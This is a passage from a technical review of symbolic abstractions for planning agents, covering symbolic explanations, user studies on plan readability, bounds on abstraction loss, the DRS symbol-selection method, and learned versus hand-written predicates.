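The designer could add predicates for damage and for people nearby, but would first have to think of them and find a way to detect each one. Kambhampati and colleagues expect most lists of concepts to be incomplete. They add that if a system is better at a task than any human, people may not have a word for the concept behind its decision, and the system would have to teach them the concept.

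### Symbols that only explain

An agent can also act without symbols and use them only to answer questions. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) show how to build symbolic explanations for an agent whose internal model is unreadable, as long as a program can try out actions in that model. People supply concepts, such as "the skull is on the left", and a classifier learns to recognise each concept from positive and negative examples. These classifiers are grounding functions, but the agent doesn't use them to make decisions.

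The process starts when a person proposes a different plan. In a modified version of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent jumps over the skull, and the person asks why it does not just walk left. The system tries the alternative in the agent's model and finds the first action that fails. It then looks for a missing precondition:

1. It lists every concept that was absent when the action failed.
2. It takes random walks from states along the two plans to find nearby states where the same action works.
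3. It crosses off any concept that is absent from one of those states, since the action evidently does not need it.
4. It offers one of the remaining concepts as the explanation.

In this example, the agent can move left only if there is no skull on the left. If the alternative would work but cost more, the system searches for concepts that raise the cost of a step. For example, attacking the skull when it is on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

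Classifiers make mistakes, so the full method does not cross off a concept after a single observation. It gives each concept a probability of being required and updates this after every sampled state in which the action works. A required concept must be present in all such states, so the classifier should nearly always report it. An irrelevant concept should turn up only as often as it does elsewhere. In simplified form, each report that the concept is present changes the probability $p$ to

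$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-e)}{p\,(1-e) + (1-p)\,f},$$

where $e$ is the chance that the classifier misses a concept that is present, and $f$ is how often it reports the concept in general. Suppose $p$ starts at 50% and $e$ is 1%. If the classifier reports the concept in 60% of all states, ten reports in a row raise $p$ to 99%. If it reports the concept in 98% of all states, the same ten reports raise $p$ only to 53%, because they would be likely anyway.

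In the experiments, the system found the correct explanation in every test case, but its confidence was only 51% for one failed action in Montezuma's Revenge because the concept was present almost everywhere. The classifiers were over 99% accurate on average, so the tests do not show how well the method works with poor ones.

The search can also reveal that a concept is missing. For example, the robot cannot pick up the toy car when it stands one centimetre from the box, but the same action works when the car is ten centimetres further away. The abstract state is identical in both cases. Every concept that was absent when the action failed is also absent when it works, so the system rules them all out as explanations. Since no candidates remain, it signals that the vocabulary is incomplete.

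The search can keep an irrelevant condition. If the table happened to be clean in every sampled state where the grasp worked, Clean(table) would survive the search, and the system would wrongly attribute the failure to dirt. The search also starts only when an action fails or its cost is too high, so it would not reveal that the robot needs a symbol for crushing a toy unless someone had already included damage in the goal or the costs.

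These explanations reveal less about the agent than a symbolic plan does. Removing HandEmpty from an operator can change the behaviour of an agent that plans with it, whereas removing a concept from Sreedharan and colleagues' system changes only the explanation. The system's explanations give the reason an alternative would fail in the task, not the reason the agent made its choice. An agent that had learned to jump at that spot because of the colour of the floor would get the same explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues also warn that explanations built from a person's own concepts can easily confirm what the person already believes.

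In return, the vocabulary does not restrict what the agent can do, and users can choose the words. After playing one puzzle game, six graduate students came up with 25 different concepts.

That game also provided a partial test of the claim that people find raw data harder to use. It was a version of Sokoban in which the player has to turn on a switch before pushing a box. Players who broke this rule had to start again and saw an explanation. For 23 people, the explanation named the missing precondition, and for the other 25 it was an image highlighting the regions an AI agent would focus on, always including the switch. The first group finished in 44 seconds on average and the second in 134. This is good evidence that a relevant symbol can help people act, although naming the missing precondition comes close to giving away the solution. The researchers excluded 12 of the 60 original participants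 because they had not reported looking at the explanation.

### Do readable plans help people?

Even if the symbols are clear, accurate and complete, readers have to draw the right conclusions from them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers claiming that people can interpret rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times. None of the 25 papers had tested this on anyone but its authors.

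They ran their own test with 62 participants, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 sets of rules for the blue team and had to judge whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, blue could still lose, or no plan could obey the rules. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Someone who always answered that every plan would win would have scored about 50%, because half of the rule sets guaranteed a win.

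Participants tended to approve the rules whether or not they worked. Whether they saw a logical formula, an English translation or a decision tree made no significant difference. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were also especially prone to overconfidence.

The result mainly challenges the idea that people can check a rule just by reading it. A single plan is easier to follow, because a set of rules permits many plans and the reader has to consider all of them. People may therefore still be able to predict a robot's next subtask from a four-line plan. But Siu and colleagues do show that precise, explained symbols are not enough for understanding.

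Controlled studies of people who read an agent's plan are few and small. In the main one, Schroder and colleagues had 35 people direct a two-armed robot to set a table, prepare a snack or clear a table. Each person tried three versions of the interface. One hid the plan, another showed only its high-level steps, and the full version also let people open each step, watch it in simulation and edit it.

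| | Plan hidden | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived transparency | 4.34 | 4.77 |
| Perceived control | 3.15 | 3.50 |

Both differences are statistically significant. The version that showed only the high-level steps did not differ significantly from either of the others on these measures. Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need to interact with a plan as well as see it. However, the full version added both detail and editing, so the study cannot separate their effects, and its 35 participants may have been too few to detect a small benefit from the high-level steps alone.

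Participants also found the full version more demanding than the version with high-level steps only, particularly when clearing the table, which was the easiest task. They were no more successful at the tasks with one version than with another. The study shows that people felt better informed, but not that they could predict the robot or prevent its mistakes.

*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot that takes part in group conversations. In the hierarchical version, the robot decides in stages that people can name, such as whether to address one person or everyone, and whether to start a topic or respond. A flat version chooses among all the combinations at once. The researchers then fitted decision trees to both versions and turned the trees into explanations. When 20 people compared the explanations for four video clips each, they chose the hierarchical one 45 times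 and the flat one 23 times (they accepted both 7 times and neither 5 times). Their satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly, at 3.59 and 3.34. The named stages therefore brought a modest benefit here, with no significant effect on how accurately the robot chose its behaviour.

How much people learn from a plan also depends on which steps they hear first. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, consider a worker who meets a robot in a warehouse and asks what it is doing. They score a possible statement $o$ by how much it would tell the worker about the robot's actual plan $\pi_R$:

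$$\text{gain}(o) = \log_2 P(o \mid \pi_R) - \log_2 \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[P(o \mid \pi)\big],$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ covers all the plans that the worker considers possible. Suppose there are four such plans, all equally likely. If all four pass through the central corridor, mentioning the corridor gains 0 bits. If only the real plan involves grabbing a red circle, mentioning the circle gains 2 bits and settles the question.

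In a user study with 12 such encounters, people worked out the robot's goal sooner when they heard the most informative steps first than when they heard the plan in order. In automated tests, telling the plan backwards was equally informative after one or two steps, because the last steps of a plan tend to achieve its goal. A worker who only wants to know where the robot is going can therefore skip most of the plan. But someone who wants to veto a dangerous step still needs to hear the routine ones, because a robot can run into a person in a corridor that every plan passes through.

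## How much performance can a fixed vocabulary cost?

A short list of symbols keeps a plan easy to read, but it also makes the agent treat different situations alike. Ignoring a toy's colour is harmless because colour never affects what the table-cleaning robot should do. But the right subtask does depend on whether the gap between the car and the box is wide enough for the gripper. An agent that looks only at OnTable(car) will choose the same subtask in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

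A vocabulary lowers performance when it merges states that have different best actions. If all the merged states share a best action, the agent loses nothing, even if some of them are far more valuable than others. But Abel points out that grouping states by their best action requires solving the task first.

### A bound on the loss

A common way to measure the damage is to compare action values. The abstraction error $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in action value between any two states that the abstraction $\phi$ merges:

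$$\varepsilon = \max_{\phi(s)=\phi(s')} \; \max_a \; |Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s',a)|.$$

Now suppose the agent plans as if each group of merged states were a single state, with rewards and transitions averaged over the group. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove a limit on what the resulting policy $\pi_\phi$ can lose, from any starting state:

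$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Averaging over a group shifts an action's value by at most $\varepsilon$. The same error can recur at every later step, shrunk by $\gamma$ each time, so the total is at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
2. The agent may overrate the action it picks by this amount and underrate the best action by the same amount. Its choice is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the best one.
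3. It may make such a mistake at every step, and adding up these losses in the same way gives another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The last two steps apply to any agent that acts on slightly wrong action values, and *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents them as a standard result.

A low $\varepsilon$ guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when $\varepsilon$ is high. For example, suppose a corridor has 20 squares, a reward of 1 at the far end and a single symbol, InCorridor, for all of them. With $\gamma = 0.9$, stepping forward is worth 1 from the last square but only 0.14 from the first, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.86 and the bound allows a loss of more than 170. The actual loss is zero because stepping forward is the right action in every square.

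### A loop of four states

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example small enough to work out in full. Four states form a loop, and in each the agent can move left, move right or stay. Any action in state 1 or 3 earns 1 point, and any action in state 2 or 4 earns nothing. Let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9.

Staying in state 1 for ever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. From state 2, the best the agent can do is to move to state 1 or 3 and stay there, which is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. All the action values follow from these two numbers:

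| State | Value of staying | Value of moving (either way) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 and 4 | 8.1 | 9 |

Suppose the agent may use only one symbol. The first candidate, Even, merges state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4. The merged states have identical action values, so $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the agent can act perfectly by staying in odd states and moving in even ones.

The second candidate, DivisibleByThree, is true only in state 3, so it merges states 1, 2 and 4. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 but 8.1 in states 2 and 4, so $\varepsilon$ is 1.9. The agent must take the same action in all three merged states, and its best choice is to keep moving in one direction, say right, until it reaches state 3.

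| Starting state | Value with Even | Value with DivisibleByThree | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 | 0.81 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.07 | 0.43 |

For DivisibleByThree, the bound is $2 \times 1.9 / 0.1^2 = 380$, but no state loses more than 0.9 or is worth more than 10. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is meaningless once it exceeds the highest possible value, which at $\gamma = 0.9$ happens when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.05. The bound is so loose here because the proof allows for a serious mistake at every step, whereas this agent makes only one, when it leaves state 1. It then reaches state 3 and stays there.

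So the bound correctly identifies what causes the loss, but it is a poor guide to how large the loss is. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) derives a bound from differences in rewards and transitions and shows that it is tight up to a constant factor. Some tasks therefore lose about that much, which limits how far better mathematics can improve the bound. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, weight such differences by how often the agent visits each state, so a bad merger of rarely visited states counts for little.

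In experiments, the loss depends on the kind of task. Abel and colleagues merged states whose action values were within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of each other, with $\gamma = 0.95$. In a taxi task, the agent lost nothing at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, where the bound would allow a loss of 16 out of a possible 20. At a slightly larger $\varepsilon$, performance collapsed. According to Abel and colleagues, an agent with a goal earns nothing once its description lacks something it needs to reach the goal. In randomly generated tasks with many nearly optimal policies, performance declined gradually as $\varepsilon$ increased. Most robot tasks, like the taxi task, have a definite goal, so one missing predicate could make the robot fail.

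The bound also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the merged problem, which an agent that learns by trial and error may not do. Abel describes three states in a row, with a large reward for staying in the third. The first two have similar action values, so an abstraction with a small $\varepsilon$ can merge them. The learning algorithm R-Max then tries left, right and stay in turn. Because it cannot tell the first two states apart, it keeps stepping back and forth between them and never discovers the third.

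### Choosing symbols by their effect on decisions

Raman and colleagues use abstraction error to choose a vocabulary. Their method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), starts with a bank of candidate symbols written by people or a language model and keeps at most $k$ of them. For each pair of states, let $D_{s,s'}$ be the largest difference in action value, and let $Y_{s,s'}$ be 1 if at least one chosen symbol distinguishes the two states and 0 otherwise. DRS picks the symbols that minimise

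$$\sum_{s,s'} D_{s,s'}\,(1 - Y_{s,s'}),$$

the total difference between the states that remain merged. It must also separate a set share of the pairs with different best actions (75% in most of the experiments). In the loop, DivisibleByThree leaves a total of 3.8, from merging state 1 with 2 and with 4, and Even leaves 0. With $k = 1$, DRS therefore chooses Even.

Raman and colleagues prove that a stricter version, which has to separate the most different pairs first, finds the vocabulary with the lowest possible $\varepsilon$. This guarantee does not cover the version they tested, which drops that requirement because it was too rigid and led to worse results in one task.

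Finding the best $k$ symbols is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Raman and colleagues prove this by translating a known hard problem, choosing $k$ sets that together cover items with the greatest total value, into a choice of symbols. Each item becomes a pair of states, one where the agent should go left and one where it should go right. Each set becomes a symbol that tells apart the two states of every item in the set. The agent earns an item's full value if it can tell the two states apart and half if it has to guess, so the best vocabulary is also the best choice of sets. In practice, agents visit few of the possible combinations of symbols. In the Atari game Pong, 228 candidate symbols could in theory describe $2^{228}$ abstract states, but 200,000 steps of play produced only 1,951. Selecting the symbols took less than ten minutes in every task.

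A more important limitation is that DRS needs action values before it can start. Raman and colleagues get them by first training an ordinary neural network on the task, without any symbols. DRS is therefore a way to replace a working but unreadable agent with a readable one. The values do not have to be exact, since an error of up to $\delta$ raises the abstraction error by at most $4\delta$. DRS can also only select symbols that are already in the bank, so if the bank has none for the gap between the car and the box, the selected vocabulary will not have one either.

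### When a symbol is sometimes wrong

All this assumes that the grounding functions are accurate. Raman and colleagues prove that if an adversary can choose where the errors fall, no selection method can keep $\varepsilon$ low, even if each grounding function is wrong in only one state. The adversary takes the two states with the most different action values and, in one of them, flips every symbol that differs between them, so both states have the same description.

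In the loop, if the grounding function for Even wrongly classifies state 1 as even, the symbol merges states 1, 2 and 4, exactly as DivisibleByThree does. This one error raises $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1.9, the highest value possible in this problem, but the average value falls only from 9.5 to 9.07. Raman and colleagues conclude that the resulting policy performs poorly, but they prove only that $\varepsilon$ becomes as large as possible.

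Random errors are easier to plan for. If a grounding function is right with probability $\delta$, independently in each state, then two states that should differ on its symbol still do so with probability

$$\delta^2 + (1-\delta)^2,$$

because the difference survives if both readings are right or both are wrong. At 95% accuracy this is about 90%, and at 85% it is only about 75%. A second version of the method, DRS-log, takes this into account, so it can favour reliable symbols or use several to separate the same pair. Two symbols with 85% accuracy would keep a pair apart about 93% of the time.

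### How well the selected symbols work

Raman and colleagues tested DRS on five tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), fetching a key and opening a door on a grid (MiniGrid), playing the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes (Glucose). The symbols were mostly thresholds on quantities such as position and speed, and each agent could use a quarter of the bank. They compared DRS with choosing symbols at random, choosing those whose truth values varied most, and a greedy method that rates each symbol by how well it accounts for differences in action values.

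They also simulated human corrections by making a random half of the chosen symbols perfectly accurate. They mostly used undertrained agents and grounding functions for this test.

| Task | Lead of DRS over the best alternative, with accurate symbols | Lead after corrections to half the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid | 28% | 87% |
| Pong | none | 4% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
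| Glucose | 44% | not tested |

In MiniGrid, DRS selected three of the four symbols for the direction the agent was facing, while the other two systematic methods selected none. Three are enough because if none of them is true, the agent must be facing the fourth direction.

The choice of symbols seems to have mattered more than the corrections. In CartPole, correcting half of the symbols improved the DRS agent's reward by only 7%, so even without corrections it would have been about 30% ahead of the corrected alternatives. Raman and colleagues say that well-chosen symbols make corrections more effective, but their theorem shows only that the better vocabulary stays ahead. The proof assumes that a lower $\varepsilon$ always means better performance, which the corridor shows is not true in general. It also assumes that the ranking of two vocabularies does not depend on their accuracy. No people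 took part in the experiment, and a real person would take time and make mistakes. A person can correct only the symbols in the vocabulary, so they can tell the table-cleaning robot that HandEmpty is false, but not that the car is too close to the box.

The most relevant comparison for a designer is between DRS and symbols chosen by hand. Raman and colleagues report that DRS recovers manually chosen sets and matches their performance, but the evidence comes from classifying photographs of birds, not from agents. Researchers usually work with a hand-picked 112 of the 312 attributes in this collection. DRS selected the same 112, and with only 80 it came within 0.6% of the manual set's performance. But taking the attributes that varied most also reproduced the manual choice. The comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer DRS over this much simpler method, and it doesn't show whether DRS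 could replace an expert who designs symbols for a robot.

### More symbols, more to read

The simplest way to reduce the loss is to add symbols, but this helps little if the agent cannot detect them reliably. In Raman and colleagues' CartPole experiments, agents with two symbols never scored above 38 on a scale from 0 to 100, while agents with three symbols and 95% detection accuracy reached 77. With 85% accuracy, no number of symbols tested raised the score above 43.

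They also give a person more to check. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked 125 people to work with explanations of an image classifier. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in a picture when an explanation used 8 concepts, but only 57% when it used 32. Most wanted no more than 32. According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which adopts this limit, the largest group preferred fewer than 16. Even with 8 concepts, participants predicted the classifier's output only slightly better than people who saw example pictures instead (65% correct compared with 60%), and individual results varied widely.

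Extra concepts may also give a reader more to go through while adding little information. In an example from *Clarity* (2026), one method described a picture with 20 concepts, 10 of them correct, and another used 54, of which 11 were correct.

Raman and colleagues' Pong agent uses a quarter of 228 symbols, or 57, which is well over the limit of 32. It is readable in that every input has a name, but few people could follow 57 changing truth values during a game. Plans stay readable with larger vocabularies than lists of concepts do, because a reader can concentrate on the atoms that each step requires or changes. The four-line plan for cleaning the table would still have four lines if the vocabulary contained a hundred predicates, but someone checking whether the plan is safe would have to consider the other predicates too.

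A hierarchical agent can also get by with fewer symbols than these experiments suggest, because Raman and colleagues' agents choose every primitive action from the symbols alone. This can go badly when the symbols are coarse. Abel gave an agent one hand-written symbol for each room of a four-room grid and reports that "learning is devastated". Such an agent has to take the same step everywhere in a room, so it cannot walk along a wall and then turn through the door. If a low-level skill handled the walking, as in Lee and colleagues' grid worlds, one symbol per room might well be enough. For a hierarchical agent, merging states under one symbol is harmful only when it hides which skill to use or whether that skill will work.

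The description can also be detailed only where detail improves performance. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that splits some regions of the state space and merges others to reduce the estimated loss. The resulting regions need not correspond to anything a person could name.

### When the task changes

Abstraction error depends on the rewards, so a vocabulary that is perfect for one task can be poor for the next. Suppose a designer has chosen Even for the four-state loop, and then state 1 loses its reward, so that only state 3 earns a point. The best possible average is now 9.03. An agent whose only symbol is Even has to treat states 1 and 3 alike, and its best policy is still to stay in both. If it starts in state 1, it stays there forever and earns nothing. Its average drops to 4.75, and retraining cannot raise it.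 DivisibleByThree, previously the worse symbol, now gives an average of 8.60.

Selecting symbols for a single task makes this problem worse, because a method like DRS would drop any symbol that the current task does not need. If nobody has penalised the table-cleaning robot for crushing toys, a predicate for damage does not affect its action values, so DRS would drop it. The robot would then lack that predicate when its next owner cares about the toys.

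One precaution is to choose the vocabulary with many tasks in mind. Abel merges two states only if they are nearly equivalent in almost all of a sample of tasks, say in a share of at least $1-\delta$. If the loss within a single task is at most $\tau$, the expected loss over all tasks is at most about

$$(1-3\delta)\,\tau + 3\delta\, V_{\max},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value. With $\delta = 0.1$, the second term alone is 30% of that maximum, although Abel notes that the actual loss is likely to be lower. He tested the method on grids where the goal moved between rooms and the colour of the floor was irrelevant. The abstraction learned to ignore the colour, and agents that used it learned faster. On a larger grid without colours, there was little to merge. The number of states fell only from about 200 to 150, and learning was no faster.

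Another precaution, including many extra symbols in case they become useful, can reduce performance, as Mustakim and Lehnert show. In their example, an agent plays the children's game of hot and cold on an endless grid, learning after each move only whether it got warmer or colder. Its abstract state is its last few moves and the responses to them, so a longer memory means more abstract states. They worked out a policy for starts within three steps of the goal and tested it from 50 steps away. A memory of one or two moves was too short to show which way to go, and four moves worked best. With longer memories, the agent made more mistakes because it often met sequences that had never come up near the goal and had to guess.

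An agent with the right abstract states also needs training that covers them. In another of their examples, a sign at the start points left or right towards the goal. An agent with one abstract state for each sign and one for the goal can find its way from any distance. But if every training run begins on the same side of the goal, the agent sees only one of the signs and never learns what to do when the other appears.

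## Do learned abstractions outperform human-written ones?

Experiments only partly support the expectation that learned abstractions perform better than human-written ones and are harder to read. That expectation arises because an algorithm can try hundreds of candidate distinctions and keep the ones that help. With learned predicates, a planner sometimes needs less search than with hand-written ones, but it solves about as many tasks at best. In agents built on large pretrained models, readable messages between the two levels have often worked better than learned codes.

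### How an algorithm scores a predicate

Newer systems still use the scoring rule from Silver and colleagues' 2022 method. The method also allows an unusually clean comparison of learned and hand-written predicates, because both go into the same planner and everything else stays the same.

The algorithm takes its candidates from a grammar, a set of rules for building predicates. Each object has numerical features, such as its height or how wet it is. The simplest candidates compare one feature with a constant, as in "wetness is at most 0.5". The grammar can also negate a predicate or apply it to every object of a type. For example, it can turn On(x, y) into "no block x is on y", which a person would call NothingAbove(y). Each such step makes a candidate more complex, and the algorithm generates the 200 simplest. It drops any candidate that matches an earlier one in every state of the demonstrations.

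The ideal way to judge a set of predicates would be to learn operators and samplers from it and time the planner on new tasks. This would take far too long, because each trial would involve training several neural networks. Silver and colleagues estimate the planning time instead. For each demonstration, the program searches for symbolic plans with the candidate predicates and compares their length $n$ with the length $n^*$ of the demonstration. It assumes that a plan can be carried out with probability

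$$p = (1-\epsilon)\,\epsilon^{|n-n^*|}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.00001.$$

A plan that is shorter than the demonstration is probably impossible, since a competent demonstrator would otherwise have used it. A plan that is longer may work, but it suggests that the planner will take a long time to reach a good one. In outline, the estimated planning time is then

$$\sum_i q_i\, t_i + \Big(1-\sum_i q_i\Big) \times 100{,}000,$$

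where $q_i$ is the chance that the $i$-th plan is the first one that works. The time $t_i$ is the number of nodes (abstract states that the search has generated) up to that point, plus a charge of 1,000 for trying to carry the plan out. The last term is a penalty in case no plan works.

The algorithm uses hill climbing, adding predicates one at a time until the average estimate stops falling. It can get stuck if a useful predicate brings no benefit until a second one is added. To check for this, the researchers added hand-written predicates one at a time in four domains, and the estimate fell with every addition. Neither the error in plan length nor the search effort, taken alone, fell steadily.

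### Four blocks and three new predicates

In one of the researchers' examples, a robot has to put block b2 on b3 and b1 on b2, but b4 is on top of b2. The robot starts with only On and OnTable. Written out, the plans would look roughly like this:

| Predicates | Plan that the search finds | Steps | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, OnTable | stack b2 on b3, stack b1 on b2 | 2 | the robot has not picked up b2 |
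| + Holding | pick up b2, stack it, pick up b1, stack it | 4 | b4 is in the way |
| + NothingAbove | pick up b4, pick up b2, stack it, pick up b1, stack it | 5 | the hand is already full |
| + HandEmpty | pick up b4, put it on the table, then continue as in the four-step plan | 6 | nothing |

If the demonstration has six steps, the formula gives the two-step plan a probability of about $10^{-20}$, the four-step plan $10^{-10}$, the five-step plan $10^{-5}$ and the six-step plan almost 1. The score averages over many demonstrations, so Holding can also improve the score in easier tasks where no block is in the way.

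In a run that the researchers print in full, the predicate they interpret as Holding is true of any block above a certain height. The algorithm did not use a feature in the data that directly records whether the robot has grasped the block. Presumably only held blocks were that high during the demonstrations, but the top block of a tall enough tower would also count as held.

### Learned against hand-written predicates

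Silver and colleagues tested the method in four simulated domains. In PickPlace1D, a robot moves blocks onto targets along a line. In Blocks, it builds towers. In Painting, it washes, dries, paints and stores small objects, and in Tools it fastens screws, nails and bolts. Most of the test tasks were larger than the training tasks, and the planner had ten seconds per test task.

| Domain | Solved with learned predicates | Solved with hand-written predicates | Solved with goal predicates only | Search nodes, learned | Search nodes, hand-written |
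|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace1D | 98.6% | 98.4% | 39.6% | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Blocks | 98.4% | 98.6% | 3.2% | 2,949 | 2,941 |
| Painting | 100% | 99.6% | 0% | 502 | 2,608 |
| Tools | 96.8% | 100% | 0% | 1,897 | 4,771 |

The goal predicates alone are almost useless in three of the domains, so the extra predicates matter. But the success rate is similar whether a person or the algorithm supplies them. The largest gap is in Tools, where the person's predicates give the higher success rate.

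The search with the learned predicates was about a fifth as large as with the hand-written ones in Painting and two fifths as large in Tools, but this saved hardly any time, partly because the planner also has to find grasps and positions for each step. Planning in Painting took 0.47 seconds with the learned predicates and 0.46 with the hand-written ones. In PickPlace1D, the learned predicates made planning about seven times faster, although both versions took less than 0.05 seconds.

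The PickPlace1D predicates show where such gains come from. The algorithm found equivalents of the hand-written predicates Held and HandEmpty and added two more, "this block is on no target" and "this target is clear". The first rules out plans that pick up a block already in place, and the second rules out plans that park a block on a target another block needs. Both are easy to understand, and an engineer could have quickly added them by hand.

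The advantage of learned predicates can depend on the planner's heuristic, a rule for estimating how far a state is from the goal. In Blocks, learned and hand-written predicates performed alike with one common heuristic. With another, hAdd, the planner needed 122 nodes with the learned predicates and 3,883 with the hand-written ones. The standard hand-written predicates include Clear, which means that a block has nothing above it and the robot isn't holding it. The algorithm used NothingAbove and NotOnAnyBlock instead. With the hand-written predicates, hAdd sometimes underestimated the distance to the goal just before the robot had to pick something up, so the planner wasted time on hopeless branches.

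The researchers added the two new predicates to the standard description by hand, gave them readable names, and removed Clear. On a problem with 36 blocks, a planner using hAdd then found a solution in 12.5 seconds, whereas it found none in two hours with the standard description. The learned abstraction kept its advantage when written in readable terms, so its advantage here came from suiting the planner and did not depend on being unreadable. The result is specific to this domain, heuristic and search method.

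Learned predicates do not always outperform hand-written ones. One alternative method added predicates only until the operators correctly predicted the next abstract state. In Blocks, it stopped after adding Holding, because On, OnTable and Holding were enough to make correct predictions on the demonstrations. The method solved 19% of the tasks in Blocks, 26% in Tools and none in Painting, far fewer than the planner with hand-written predicates solved.

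### What people still contributed

Calling these predicates "learned" understates how much people supplied. People wrote the goal predicates, the grammar and the skills, and chose the features. In Painting, the robot receives a number for how dirty each object is, so the algorithm only has to find a threshold, which is much easier than finding dirt in a camera image.

People also supplied the demonstrations indirectly, by running a planner with the hand-written predicates. The algorithm therefore learned from solutions found using a good human abstraction. It did not see the hand-written predicates, but its score relies on the demonstrations being nearly as short as possible, and a planner with good predicates produces such demonstrations. Less skilled demonstrators might have misled the algorithm.

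The grammar limits what the algorithm can discover. A screwdriver in Tools works only if its shape is close to the screw's, but the grammar cannot compare the features of two objects, so the planner has to find a suitable screwdriver by trial and error. When Silver and colleagues allowed it to try only one symbolic plan per task, its success rate in Tools fell from 96.8% to 42.8%. The table-cleaning robot would face the same problem, because the gap between the car and the box also depends on the positions of two objects. With this grammar, the robot could not invent "too close to grasp" and would lack that state just as if a designer had forgotten it.

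Learning the predicates saves people work, but the process is slower and the result is less readable. Learning the Tools abstraction took more than five hours of computation, compared with three minutes when a person supplied the predicates, not counting the time spent writing them. The learned vocabulary averaged 27 predicates, including the six for goals. In the published run, the operator for picking up a screwdriver requires that no screw is fastened yet.

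This condition makes no physical sense. The method for learning operators included it because it keeps every atom that was true in all the relevant examples. The training tasks contained only two fasteners each, so the robot evidently never had to pick up a screwdriver after fastening a screw. A person who reads the operator can notice the mistake and delete the condition, which is a good reason to prefer a readable formula, even an unnamed one.

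### Predicates without a formula

A neural network can represent distinctions that the grammar cannot. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* introduced IVNTR, a method that trains a network as the grounding function for each new predicate. As with the table-cleaning robot, the network learns from how the predicate should change. But IVNTR finds the patterns of change by search instead of getting them from a language model.

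A pattern assigns each action +1 if the action makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes the predicate false and 0 if it changes nothing. Suppose a pattern has +1 for both looking at an object and grasping it, and the robot always looks just before it grasps. The predicate must then be both true and false in the state between the two actions, true because the robot has just looked and false because it has not yet grasped. No network can output both values for the same state, so its error stays high and the program rejects the pattern.

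With ten actions there are $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, possible patterns, and testing each one requires training a network. The search therefore starts with all zeros and adds one change at a time. If the network has a large error for an action marked as changing nothing, the program tries a change for that action next. Once it has a pool of trained predicates, it selects among them with Silver and colleagues' score.

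The researchers compared IVNTR with a hand-engineered planner for each of six simulated domains, using test tasks with more objects than the training tasks.

| Domain | Hand-engineered planner | IVNTR |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 100% | 93.2% |
| Blocks (packing pairs) | 100% | 82.0% |
| Measuring body temperatures | 100% | 88.4% |
| Measuring, with platforms to climb | 81.6% | 65.6% |
| Carrying an object, with platforms to climb | 82.0% | 53.2% |
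| Engraving blocks to fit together | 100% | 79.2% |

IVNTR did much better than other learning methods. The grammar-based method solved no tasks in the first five domains and does not apply to the sixth, where the robot receives a cloud of 3D points for each block. But the hand-engineered planner beat IVNTR in every domain, by an average of 17 percentage points. On a real four-legged robot, the gap was small. The hand-engineered planner succeeded in 83% of attempts at measuring, against 78% for IVNTR, and 59% at carrying, against 55%. With 18 tasks in each domain and most failures due to perception or localisation, these small differences on the robot are weak evidence that the hand-engineered planner is better.

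In Blocks, the hand-designed predicates achieved 100% success with hand-written grounding functions. When networks had to learn the same predicates from their patterns of change, success was 62.8%, compared with 82.0% for the patterns that IVNTR found itself. The researchers take this difference as a sign that one can improve on human abstractions, but it shows only that some human concepts are hard for these networks to learn from changes alone. That is a reason to choose different concepts if a network has to detect them, but not evidence that the human concepts are worse for planning.

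The new predicates have labels such as P3_0. A reader can work out the role of some of them from the operators. In Satellites, calibrating an instrument makes P1_0 true of the satellite, and the satellite cannot take a reading unless P1_0 is true, so "Calibrated" could well replace the label. Firing Chemical X at a target makes P2_0 true, and the camera needs P2_0. A person could rename both predicates and follow the plan without difficulty.

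Neural predicates are less transparent than grammar predicates, even though plans that use them look just as tidy. A grammar predicate has a formula, such as "height above 0.875", which an engineer can inspect for mistakes. The operators do not show which states make a neural predicate true, so the engineer has to test it on many states and may miss an unusual case.

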